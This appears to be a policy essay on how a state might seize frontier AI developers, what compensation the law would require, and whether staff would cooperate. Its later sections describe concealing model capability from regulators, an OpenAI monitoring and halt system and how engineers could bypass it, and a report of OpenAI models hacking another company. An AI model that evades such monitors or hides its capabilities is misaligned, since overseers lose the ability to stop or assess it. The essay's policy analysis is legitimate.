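The two leading American developers are each worth more than $900 billion at current valuations. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, implying a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By the end of the first day of trading, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The share price then fell to roughly $82 before climbing above $120 on 3 December, when the company was worth about $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's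 *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). With q at 20% and no compensation, resistance would have been worth $300 billion at the offering price and $440 billion two weeks later.

OpenAI's value is harder to estimate because its shares don't trade publicly. It raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). At that valuation, the same formula gives $250 billion. But in early December OpenAI was still struggling to raise the rest of the $20 billion it wanted (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*), so its owners may have less to lose than that valuation implies.

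The people who decide whether to resist may not be the ones with the most money at stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, its seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters but no claim on profits. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Whatever ordinary shares the founders own, their choice might depend more on whether they trust the government with their models than on money. They could fight harder than the formula predicts, or hand over the company willingly if they agreed that it had become too dangerous.

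A government could try to take only the shares that carry control. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) argues that this might cost far less than buying the company, though shareholders would sue. The other investors would keep their shares, but the share price would probably fall once the government took control. If their shares were worth $2.2 trillion and fell 30%, they would lose $660 billion, perhaps without compensation. A seizure that costs the government less can therefore give the owners just as much reason to fight it.

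### The money available for a political fight

Owners can also resist through politics, where the AI industry already has experience. Developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the industry's super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races.

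The donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, the biggest network, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores in one New York primary. Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, lost.

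The spending shows that people with a stake in AI can raise large sums quickly, but not that they were defending themselves against a takeover. It also achieved less than they might have hoped. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

But $180 million is tiny compared with what owners could lose in a takeover. If a $1.5 trillion company faced seizure without compensation, its owners would break even on that spending, on average, by raising their chance of keeping the company by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Owners who expected a seizure could afford to spend many times more and focus on the few officials and legislators with a say in it.

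### Hiding strength instead of weakness

A bank near failure has good reason to make its accounts look healthy, because bad news can cause a run and lead the government to appoint a receiver. A developer that feared a takeover because of what its models could do might instead want its most capable model to look ordinary, at least to the government.

Suppose the law allows a takeover once a model passes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon. A developer is worth $900 billion just below the threshold and would be worth $1,000 billion above it if it were safe from seizure. If crossing the threshold brings a 20% chance of seizure without compensation, the company's expected value to its owners falls to $800 billion, so they prefer to stay below.

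Owners could stay below the threshold honestly, by not building the more capable model. They could also build it but avoid finding out how capable it is, for instance by testing it without the tools that skilled users would give it. Or they could release a weaker version and keep the strong one for their own research. In the last two cases, the official score would stay below the threshold even though the stronger model might be dangerous enough to exceed it.

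If crossing the threshold would raise the company's value to $1,500 billion, its expected value is $1,200 billion even with the risk of seizure, and the owners prefer to cross. They may also cross because of competition. If rivals with better models would cut a cautious developer's value to $700 billion, the owners do better by crossing, which has an expected value of $800 billion. This pressure seems real. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as telling investors that its core business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

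A developer that crosses the threshold might then want to grow quickly, so that a takeover would disrupt too many customers. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, sees a similar incentive in OpenAI's deals with chipmakers, large companies and foreign governments. He argues that the company benefits from making it hard for Washington to stop supporting AI, whether or not it ever needs a bailout. The same ties could make officials hesitate to seize a developer, but the strategy could backfire if officials decide that the services are too important to leave in private hands.

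No takeover law of this kind exists yet, so these responses are predictions based on owners' incentives. Developers also have strong reasons to advertise what their models can do, because they need customers and investors, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads its shareholders. Outsiders can sometimes discover what a developer conceals, too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amazon researchers found they could get Anthropic's Fable model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that the finding reached the White House. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells competing models. But its researchers tested Fable after its release, and a rival would find it much harder to examine a model that never leaves its developer's computers.

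### Asking owners to plan their own removal

A living will depends on the firm's help. A bank's plan describes a situation in which the shareholders have probably already lost everything, so writing a good one takes work but does them little other harm. Regulators can also penalize a bank that writes a poor plan.

A useful living will for a developer would list where every copy of the model weights is, who holds the passwords, which engineers are essential, and how to lock out the current managers. All of this would make a takeover easier. If a good plan cut the owners' chance of successful resistance from 20% to 10%, it would cost the owners of a $900 billion company up to $90 billion. A fine of a few million dollars for a poor plan would therefore give them little reason to write a good one.

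An authority should expect resolution plans that are long and filed on time but not very helpful. A developer could follow every instruction and still file a plan that works only if its chief executive cooperates. It could also make its systems too complicated for anyone else to run, and bad faith would be hard to prove because there might be ordinary engineering reasons for the complexity.

Some parts of the plan would be more reliable because the developer's interests overlap with the authority's. A developer wants to know where its weights are so that it can protect them from theft, and it needs backup arrangements in case a data center burns down. Their interests diverge over the transfer of control away from the present owners, which is the part the authority would most need to work. In Britain, the Bank of England writes the resolution plans itself and can order a bank to remove obstacles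 to resolution. An authority for AI could likewise send its own engineers to write the plan and rehearse parts of it on the developer's systems. The authority would then depend less on the owners, but they would still know much more about the company than its engineers did.

### Investment before any takeover

Investors would react to a takeover power long before the state used it, and their reaction would depend on whether the power applied to failing or successful companies.

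A start-up with a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of being worth $20 million has an expected value of $118 million. If the state seizes half of all failures without compensation, as a crude version of bank resolution might, the expected value falls to $109 million. If it seizes half of all successes instead, the value falls to $68 million. Investors in risky companies are paying mostly for the small chance of a huge success, so a power to seize the most successful firms costs them far more than a power to seize failing ones.

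Some advocates might want less investment. If a technology endangers outsiders who have no say in it, investors may already be putting too much money into it. But the threat of seizure is a blunt way to discourage them. It could push work abroad or into projects that stop just short of the threshold, and owners who expected to lose a company soon would have less reason to pay for security improvements that take years. The threat would give investors a reason to fund safety work only if a developer could avoid seizure by making a powerful model safe, which a trigger based on capability alone would not allow.

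Investors' response to state action was tested recently. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 over concerns that users could get around its safeguards. Semafor reported that the controls complicated Anthropic's plans for a share sale. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* (2026) argued that future revenue becomes harder to predict if a company can lose much of the market for its best product. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion in November after warning investors of possible "disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). The offering valued the company below the $2 trillion that some had expected, but political risk was only one of several possible reasons. Investors will evidently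 tolerate a temporary restriction on a product, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that let the state take the whole company.

Public ownership of some shares would leave private owners with less to lose in a takeover, but it would also give the state a financial interest in the company's growth. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock, and President Trump has discussed voluntary government stakes. If the state already owned half a company, private owners would have half as much to lose. But even a 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion comes to $60 billion, and officials who ordered a halt to dangerous work would be reducing the value of that public asset.

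### Losses that fall on outsiders

Limited liability protects a rich developer's owners, as it does the owners of a failing bank. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists this among the reasons that companies take too little care, along with the hope of a government bailout, and examines how far it applies to frontier AI.

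Suppose a developer worth $900 billion is deciding whether to release a model. The release has a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. If the damage occurs, the owners lose their $900 billion and outsiders bear the other $19.1 trillion. On average, the owners gain $90 billion and outsiders lose $191 billion. The release is a good bet for shareholders even though it is a bad one for society, like the bank's gamble with its depositors' money.

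A high valuation gives owners a reason to avoid smaller disasters. If the damage would be $500 billion, a company worth $900 billion could pay for all of it, but one worth $10 billion would leave outsiders with nearly the whole loss. This protection is limited because owners can't lose more than the company is worth, however large the damage. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and no company is worth enough to pay for that. So although the owners of a successful developer can have more to lose from a takeover than a failed bank's owners do, they can still have too little to lose from a catastrophe.

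## What the state would owe the owners

The "no creditor worse off" rule seldom gives a failed bank's shareholders anything, because they would also have received nothing in an ordinary insolvency. In Britain and the European Union, the valuer who compares the two outcomes assumes that the bank went into insolvency on the day of the takeover, without special public support.

Under the same comparison, the state would owe the owners of a successful developer a very different amount. The failed bank in the earlier example had debts of 92 and assets that would raise only 85 in a hurried sale. A successful developer might owe its lenders $50 billion and have shares worth $900 billion.

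| | Insolvent bank | Developer sold whole ($bn) | Developer broken up ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeds of sale | 85 | 950 | 150 |
| Debts | 92 | 50 | 50 |
| Left for shareholders | 0 | 900 | 100 |

Without the takeover, the developer's owners would still have a company worth $900 billion, so a rule that leaves nobody worse off would require the state to pay them about that much. A government might prefer to assume a break-up, in which a liquidator sells the chips and buildings and gets little for half-finished research. That assumption is fair to a bank's owners because they were already facing insolvency, which the developer's owners were not.

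To pay less, the government would have to defend a different assumption about what would have happened if it had not intervened. In this example, the choice of assumption changes the amount owed by $800 billion. Bank and insurance investors have disputed the same choice in court.

### Northern Rock, AIG and Credit Suisse

Northern Rock, Britain's eighth-largest bank, had more assets than debts on its balance sheet when it ran out of cash in 2007. It had financed its mortgages by borrowing from markets that then stopped lending. After the BBC reported its difficulties, customers withdrew £4.45 billion in three days. By the end of the year, the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion and the Treasury had guaranteed another £29 billion. The government nationalized it in February 2008, when the stock market still valued it at about £379 million.

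The compensation law required the valuer to assume that all this help had been withdrawn, that no more would come, and that the bank was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. On those assumptions, he valued the shares at nothing. The English Court of Appeal accepted in 2009 that the aim was to put shareholders where they would have been without the emergency loans, according to Maitland Chambers' *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners* (2009).

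The shareholders took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. One of them, the investment fund SRM Global, had built up its 11.5% stake after the rescue began. The shareholders argued that someone who saves another person's perishable goods deserves a reward but may not keep them. They added that the government had charged a penal rate of interest and expected to sell the bank at a profit.

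In *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the shareholders' complaint. It acknowledged that a state can normally take property without payment only in exceptional circumstances. But it reasoned that Northern Rock had survived on public loans, and that the state had good reason to keep the value those loans had created, since paying it to shareholders would encourage other banks to count on a rescue. The Court of Appeal upheld the nil valuation in May 2013, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013).

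That reasoning doesn't fit a developer with paying customers and willing investors, because its value doesn't depend on emergency loans. The reasoning might apply to part of the company's value if the government had been supporting it, for example by guaranteeing the debt on its data centers.

The American insurer AIG also faced bankruptcy when the government stepped in. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion and the government received 79.9% of its equity. AIG's board accepted the terms, with one director dissenting. Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive, later sued for more than $20 billion. A judge held that the government had no legal power to demand shares in return for the loan. He awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan the shares would have been worthless. By then, the government had sold its stake at a gain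 of at least $17.6 billion.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned even the finding of illegality in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017). It held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and AIG's board had refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

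The owners of a financially sound developer could prove a real loss, so a government that seized the company illegally could not expect to avoid compensating them. The ruling on who may sue could still hurt the owners. If officials gained control by making the company issue new shares, the right to sue might belong to the company, and the government could then replace its directors. The owners would have a much stronger case in their own names if the state took their existing shares.

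Credit Suisse is the closest of the three to a sound developer, because it met its capital requirements on the day its investors lost their money. On 19 March 2023, as part of the bank's rescue by UBS, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Holders of these "AT1" bonds agree to lose everything if a crisis defined in the contract occurs. About 3,000 of them appealed the order.

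In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's write-off order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court found that the crisis defined in the contract had not occurred, because the bank had enough capital and the official help had only given it cash. It also found that FINMA lacked a clear legal power to take away property on this scale. The government had added such a power to an emergency ordinance on the day of the write-off, but the court found that addition unconstitutional.

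The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their bonds back. FINMA announced that it would appeal, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), and the government's side has since won several related disputes:

- In March 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court refused three bondholders access to confidential discussions between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026).
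- An appeals court in New York rejected a bondholders' suit in July, as reported by Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*.
- The Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a claim for damages from the state, according to Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*.
- In October it allowed the government to cancel senior managers' bonuses, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). A lower court had held that the government could only suspend them.

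The bond case itself was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bondholders may well lose, but more than three and a half years after the Swiss state acted in a weekend, the courts have not settled whether it acted lawfully. A government that created its takeover power on the day it seized a developer could expect a similar wait, with far more money at stake.

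### What the US Constitution would require

European human rights law lets a state pay less than market value for some public purposes. The US Constitution is stricter. When the government takes private property for public use, which lawyers call a taking, it must pay "just compensation". That normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. (Payment alone doesn't make a seizure lawful. The president also needs legal authority, which was missing when the government seized the steel mills in 1952.)

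The obvious starting point for valuing a listed company is its share price, but the amount owed would depend on the date chosen. Anthropic's value rose from about $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion within weeks of its share sale, so the choice of date could change the compensation by about $700 billion. News of a coming seizure would also lower the price, though courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself. OpenAI has no public share price, so each side would hire experts to value the company and a judge would have to decide the amount.

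A government that needed control for only a few months might expect a smaller bill. Two cases from the Second World War show what that bill could include.

The US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, in 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until 1946. The owners had no other plant, so they lost their customers. The government was willing to pay rent and repair the equipment. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that it also had to pay for any lasting loss of the customer base. When the state takes a building for good, it usually owes nothing for lost trade because the owner can reopen somewhere else, whereas Kimball's owners had to wait to get their plant back.

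The second case began in May 1943, when President Roosevelt seized coal mines to keep a strike from interrupting production. Pewee Coal's managers kept running their mine, but as agents of the government, and the company lost about $36,000 before it regained control in October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), again by five to four, the Supreme Court held that the seizure was a taking and upheld an award of about $2,200 for extra labor costs the government had imposed. Four of the justices in the majority thought that a government running a business should bear the losses, as any other operator would. The fifth would have made the government pay only for losses its involvement had caused.

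Suppose the state runs a developer for six months and hands it back worth $700 billion instead of $900 billion, because rivals have released better models and some of the best researchers have left. Citing *Kimball*, the owners would claim the lost $200 billion on top of a fee for the use of the company. The government would reply that the rivals would have caught up anyway. If the developer was already losing $11 billion a quarter, the amount owed would also depend on the disagreement in *Pewee*. On the broader view, the government would have to absorb all $22 billion of operating losses over the six months, and on the narrower one, only any losses it had added.

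A state that wanted only the model would still have to deal with property rights. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, because a mathematical training process produces them and they have no human author, so companies rely mostly on secrecy to protect them. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property. Monsanto had given the government confidential data about a pesticide, some of it under a legal promise of secrecy. The Court held that the government would have to pay Monsanto if it used the data covered by that promise to approve competitors' products.

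If officials copied a developer's weights and kept the copy secret, the developer might lose little money, since it could go on selling access to the model. But publishing the weights would permanently end their secrecy. In another case that Musser describes, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. So a government could owe billions for revealing a model even if the owners kept all their shares in the company.

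The *Monsanto* decision also helps a government that wants to act first and pay later. The law at issue required pesticide companies to arbitrate the value of their trade secrets before they could go to court, and the justices accepted this. Musser thinks a similar procedure for AI would make judges less likely to strike down a whole statute. The procedure would work much like bank resolution, where the takeover goes ahead and investors argue about money afterwards.

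The state usually owes much less, and often nothing, if it regulates a company without taking anything from it. In those cases, courts weigh how much value the rule destroys, whether it upsets investors' reasonable expectations, and how closely it resembles an outright seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it took. The Court acknowledged that a limit on sales might have cost the growers just as much without creating the same duty to pay.

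The purpose of a takeover therefore affects how much the government owes the owners. If it only wants to halt dangerous work, it can order the developer to stop, leave the owners in possession and have a fair chance of paying nothing. If it puts its own guards in the data centers and decides who may use the weights, the case for compensation is stronger, because its actions are closer to the Army's takeover of the laundry. If it runs the company and sells its products, it will find it very hard to deny that it has taken property.

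### Must the state pay for a dangerous business?

Advocates of a takeover can argue that the state shouldn't have to pay the owners $900 billion for stopping them from endangering the public, because nobody has a right to do that.

American law supports this up to a point. Peter Mugler owned a brewery in Salina, Kansas, worth about $10,000. After the state banned alcohol, the building was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. The Supreme Court decided in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed him nothing. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court made it harder for states to wipe out the value of land without paying, but made an exception for dangers that the law of property and nuisance already forbids. Its example was a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The state could order the plant's removal without compensating the owner, even if the land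 was good for nothing else.

Emergencies can have the same effect. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that the government did not have to pay for the terminals. A government that erased a model's weights because thieves were about to copy them could make a similar argument.

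In all these examples the state prevents the use of something dangerous. If Kansas had instead taken over Mugler's brewery and sold the beer, it could hardly have claimed that the beer was worthless because it was harmful.

This distinction is hard to apply to a frontier model, because the same weights can do both useful and harmful work. Suppose a developer is worth $900 billion, of which $500 billion comes from ordinary products and $400 billion from a new model that finds flaws in software. The model would be worth $250 billion if the developer sold it only to customers it had checked. The other $150 billion comes from selling it to anyone who pays, including criminals. The state could ban those unchecked sales, probably without paying compensation, and the company would then be worth $750 billion. That seems a fair price for the government to pay if it takes over the company and runs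 the model under the same restrictions.

If nobody could use the model safely, the fair price would drop to $500 billion, so officials would have an interest in claiming that it was unsafe for anyone to use. But if they paid $500 billion and then gave the model to an intelligence agency, they would be using something they had valued at nothing. One remedy is to let the owners reopen the valuation if the state later uses the model.

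A subtler argument for paying less resembles the reasoning about Northern Rock. A market price includes profits from risks that other people bear. In the earlier example of a risky release, shareholders would gain $90 billion on average, while outsiders would lose $191 billion. Investors would add that $90 billion to the share price. If the company had to insure the public against the damage, the release would lose money and the $90 billion would disappear. The public was in effect supporting the share price by bearing an uninsured risk, and arguably it shouldn't have to pay shareholders for the value its support created.

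The compensation owed depends heavily on the estimated probability of disaster. The calculation assumed a 1% chance of a $20 trillion disaster. If the chance were 0.2%, outsiders would expect to lose only about $38 billion, and the company could pay for the insurance and still come out $60 billion ahead. Nobody can measure such a probability well enough to determine a payment this large, and the government would have a conflict of interest because it would both estimate the danger and pay the compensation. The regulator that seized Franklin Savings had a similar conflict when it ordered the write-downs that confirmed its own forecast.

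A government might also argue that investors knew the risks, because Anthropic warned them about both catastrophic harm and hostile regulation before it sold them shares. Those warnings make it harder to claim that strict regulation came as a surprise. They are a much weaker defense of seizure without compensation, because by that reasoning any company could lose its constitutional protection by disclosing its risks honestly.

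### The prices that people have proposed

The most detailed alternative to market value is the formula in the Won't Get Fooled Again Act. New Consensus would value a company by adding its tangible assets, at their current liquidation value, to its "proven" intellectual property (patents and software that have already earned revenue), then subtracting its debts. Goodwill, brand value and expected growth would count as zero. If there were a glut of AI chips, the state would pay the depressed price for them, regardless of what the company had spent.

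Suppose the $900 billion developer has equipment worth $60 billion, proven intellectual property worth $40 billion and debts of $50 billion. The formula gives a price of $50 billion. A finished but unreleased model would add nothing to that price, even if it was the reason for the takeover, because it would have no record of revenue.

New Consensus wrote the formula for failed companies, which may have little goodwill to exclude. Congress probably couldn't use it on a sound company. Congress once ordered the purchase of a privately owned lock and dam in Pennsylvania and instructed that the price exclude the company's right to collect tolls. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court ruled that the owners must be paid for that right, and that judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. An AI developer's expected profits are comparable to those tolls.

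Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax payable in stock. According to American Action Forum's *AI*, the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the fund holding the shares could make payments to the public. Sanders argues that the public already has a claim to the wealth because developers built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. His argument does not depend on a developer failing or its models being dangerous.

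The legal scholar Ilya Somin replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this would be an unconstitutional taking, because stock is private property even if the state takes only half of it. The Supreme Court once ruled that a cable box on a landlord's roof was a taking, although it occupied very little of the building. Somin argues that calling the transfer a tax doesn't make it constitutional, because a state could then take anyone's house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land rights. He also thinks that the argument from collective knowledge would justify confiscating nearly anything, and that people whose work was copied illegally should sue for damages.

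Somin's constitutional argument is convincing against a plan that demands shares to gain control. It would be weaker against a tax payable in cash, which he grants can sometimes be hard to tell from a taking. Opponents of a cash tax on shareholdings would probably rely on another part of the Constitution, which requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. Somin also concedes that it is less obviously unconstitutional for the government to obtain stakes through bargaining and pressure, as the Trump administration has done with other companies.

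The journalist Spencer Ackerman would pay the owners almost nothing. Ackerman (2026) wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that they "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it", and his subtitle offers them $20 and bus fare. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and wants to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. He was partly responding to a reader who had pointed out how much France paid for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. But no statute can remove the constitutional duty to pay. Paying almost nothing would require either a constitutional amendment or judges willing to treat the whole company as a public danger, which they would be unlikely to do while the government kept it running.

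For the same developer, the proposals compare like this:

| Price | State pays ($bn) | Owners lose ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Full market value | 900 | 0 |
| Asset-based formula | 50 | 850 |
| Half the stock, unpaid | 0 | at least 450 |
| Confiscation | 0 | 900 |

If the owners have a 20% chance of defeating the plan, resisting it is worth up to a fifth of what they would lose. That fifth is $170 billion under the asset-based formula, which pays them $50 billion, and $180 billion under confiscation, so the payment would gain the state very little cooperation.

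### Paying enough without rewarding danger

Full payment removes the owners' financial reason to resist a takeover, but it also removes a reason for caution. Bank owners who know they will lose their whole investment if the bank fails have a reason to keep it sound, at least until it is so close to failure that gambling looks attractive. An AI developer's owners would face no such penalty if the state bought them out at the market price.

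Recall the developer worth $900 billion just below a capability threshold and $1,000 billion above it, whose owners stay below because crossing brings a 20% chance of seizure without compensation. With full compensation, crossing is worth $1,000 billion to them, so they cross. If the state pays C billion dollars, the owners prefer to cross whenever

**0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × C > 900**

which is true for any C above 500. To deter them, the state has to offer less than $500 billion for a company worth twice that. But at $500 billion, a 20% chance of fighting off the seizure is worth $100 billion to them. No single price in this example both discourages the dangerous model and secures the owners' cooperation.

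The state could pay the owners more if it were more likely to carry out a seizure. If seizure were certain, it could pay $900 billion, the company's value before it crossed, and the owners would gain nothing by crossing. They would also have only $100 billion to gain by fighting the seizure. The less likely the owners think a seizure is, the harsher its terms must be to deter them, and owners will fight harder to prevent a seizure on harsher terms.

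Full payment could even encourage a developer to continue when it would otherwise have given up. A company losing ground to its rivals might build something alarming in the hope that the government would buy it while its shares were high, leaving taxpayers with the risk. The government would pay full price even for a business it meant to shut down. At Anthropic's recent value of $2.2 trillion, the price would be roughly two-fifths of a year's federal revenue, and officials who had to find that much money might delay a takeover they believed was necessary.

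The state could pay for the property and punish misconduct separately. Owners would receive the market value, minus fines if the company had hidden test results or ignored an order to stop. Managers could lose their bonuses, as they did at Credit Suisse. This approach would keep some of the discipline of bank resolution and be easier to defend in court than an artificially low price. But officials would have to prove misconduct, and a developer that crossed the threshold openly without breaking any rule would still receive the full market value.

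## Whether a takeover works if the staff object

Even if the owners accept the state's price, they can't hand over everything that makes their company valuable. A bank's value lies mostly in contracts, which bind its customers whoever is in charge. Someone with a ten-year loan from SVB had to keep paying after the FDIC took over, and later after First Citizens did. SVB's staff knew useful things about borrowers, but much of that knowledge was in files a buyer could read.

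An AI developer's value lies in its model weights, its computing equipment and the know-how of its staff. The state can seize weights and equipment, though it may have to deal with a cloud company if the developer rents its chips. It can't seize know-how, because the US Constitution bans forced labor and American courts don't order people to stay in a job. California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from working for a competitor.

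Bank employees can quit too, so the FDIC pays them to stay. On the night it took over SVB, it emailed the staff an offer of 45 days' employment at one and a half times their salary (Nguyen and Schroeder, 2023). The bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. The FDIC told most of them to keep working from home and planned to let them go after the 45 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (2023). A spokesperson told Bloomberg (2023) that asking employees to stay is one of the first things the FDIC does as receiver.

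The extra pay came to only about three weeks' salary, but the FDIC didn't need the staff for long, since it agreed the sale on the sixteenth day. The employees also had little left to protect, because many had held shares in the bank and lost millions when it collapsed (Pringle, 2023).

The same offer would look small to a developer's staff. An engineer with a salary of $500,000 would get about $31,000 extra. If the same engineer owned $10 million of shares and the state took them without paying, the loss would be more than 300 times as large. The state could offer more. Paying 500 key people $10 million each to stay would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of the price of a $900 billion company. Winning over the staff would therefore cost far less than buying out the owners, if the staff cared mainly about money.

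### How many people each aim needs

The state needs much less help from the staff to stop a developer's work than to continue it. The estimates in the table are rough because no government has yet taken over a frontier developer. The table divides "run" into two rows because keeping a service going is much easier than improving it.

| Aim | Staff who must cooperate | For how long | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
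| Halt new training | A handful with the right access | Minutes to stop, though outsiders may have to enforce the halt for years | Can keep using released models |
| Secure weights and equipment | Dozens who know where the copies and passwords are | Days or weeks, until the authority controls access | May face interruptions |
| Run existing services | Perhaps hundreds of engineers and safety staff | Months, until customers can switch | Keep a service that slowly falls behind |
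| Run the firm and keep it advancing | Most of its best researchers | Years | Get better models, if it works |

OpenAI has built a system that could allow a quick halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company contains its models during training, monitors them when its staff use them, and restricts them after release. Models train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A central system called Control Room can also stop research jobs on command. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

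Each time a research job requests output from a model, the servers check whether the job is still allowed to run. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the servers reject the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers briefly store recent permissions, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers reject every request until it works again.

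This design would help a government that faced hostile staff, because anyone who sabotaged Control Room would stop the models. But engineers with enough access could probably remove the permission check from the servers, or run a copy of the weights somewhere else. Control Room may also be unable to stop pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a fixed stock of data without producing output of its own. Officials might have to stop it by canceling the job separately or cutting the power.

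OpenAI also gives individual managers the power to block a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for a structured safety argument before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. If they work as described, a government that got one official onto the review panel could block a run even if everyone else at the company wanted it, but it could not use the veto to make the company train a better model.

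So far, OpenAI's own managers have given the orders to stop. For example, they paused some training for two weeks after OpenAI's models hacked another company (Fortune, 2026). A company expecting a hostile takeover could remove its halt system before officials arrived, unless the law required it to keep one.

A halt also has to last. Researchers who can no longer train a model at one company can join another and start again, so officials might need inspectors at every large data center in the country. But those inspectors wouldn't have to come from the developer's staff, and they would need to understand much less than the people who built the model.

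Customers might hardly notice a halt to research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI serves them from separate, more centralized systems, which have their own procedures for taking a model offline. The government could therefore stop training and leave existing products running. If a released model was itself dangerous, officials would have to withdraw it, and its users would have to switch to an older model or a competitor's.

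Securing the weights is harder if the staff object, because one angry employee can leak them. Suppose 200 people can copy the weights, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them in protest at a takeover. The chance of at least one leak is then 87%. With 20 such people, it is 18%. Criminal penalties for stealing trade secrets might lower the 1%, but the authority would still want to cut off most people's access within hours. To do that safely, it would need help from the few who know where all the copies are. It might also lock out engineers it needed to keep the service running.

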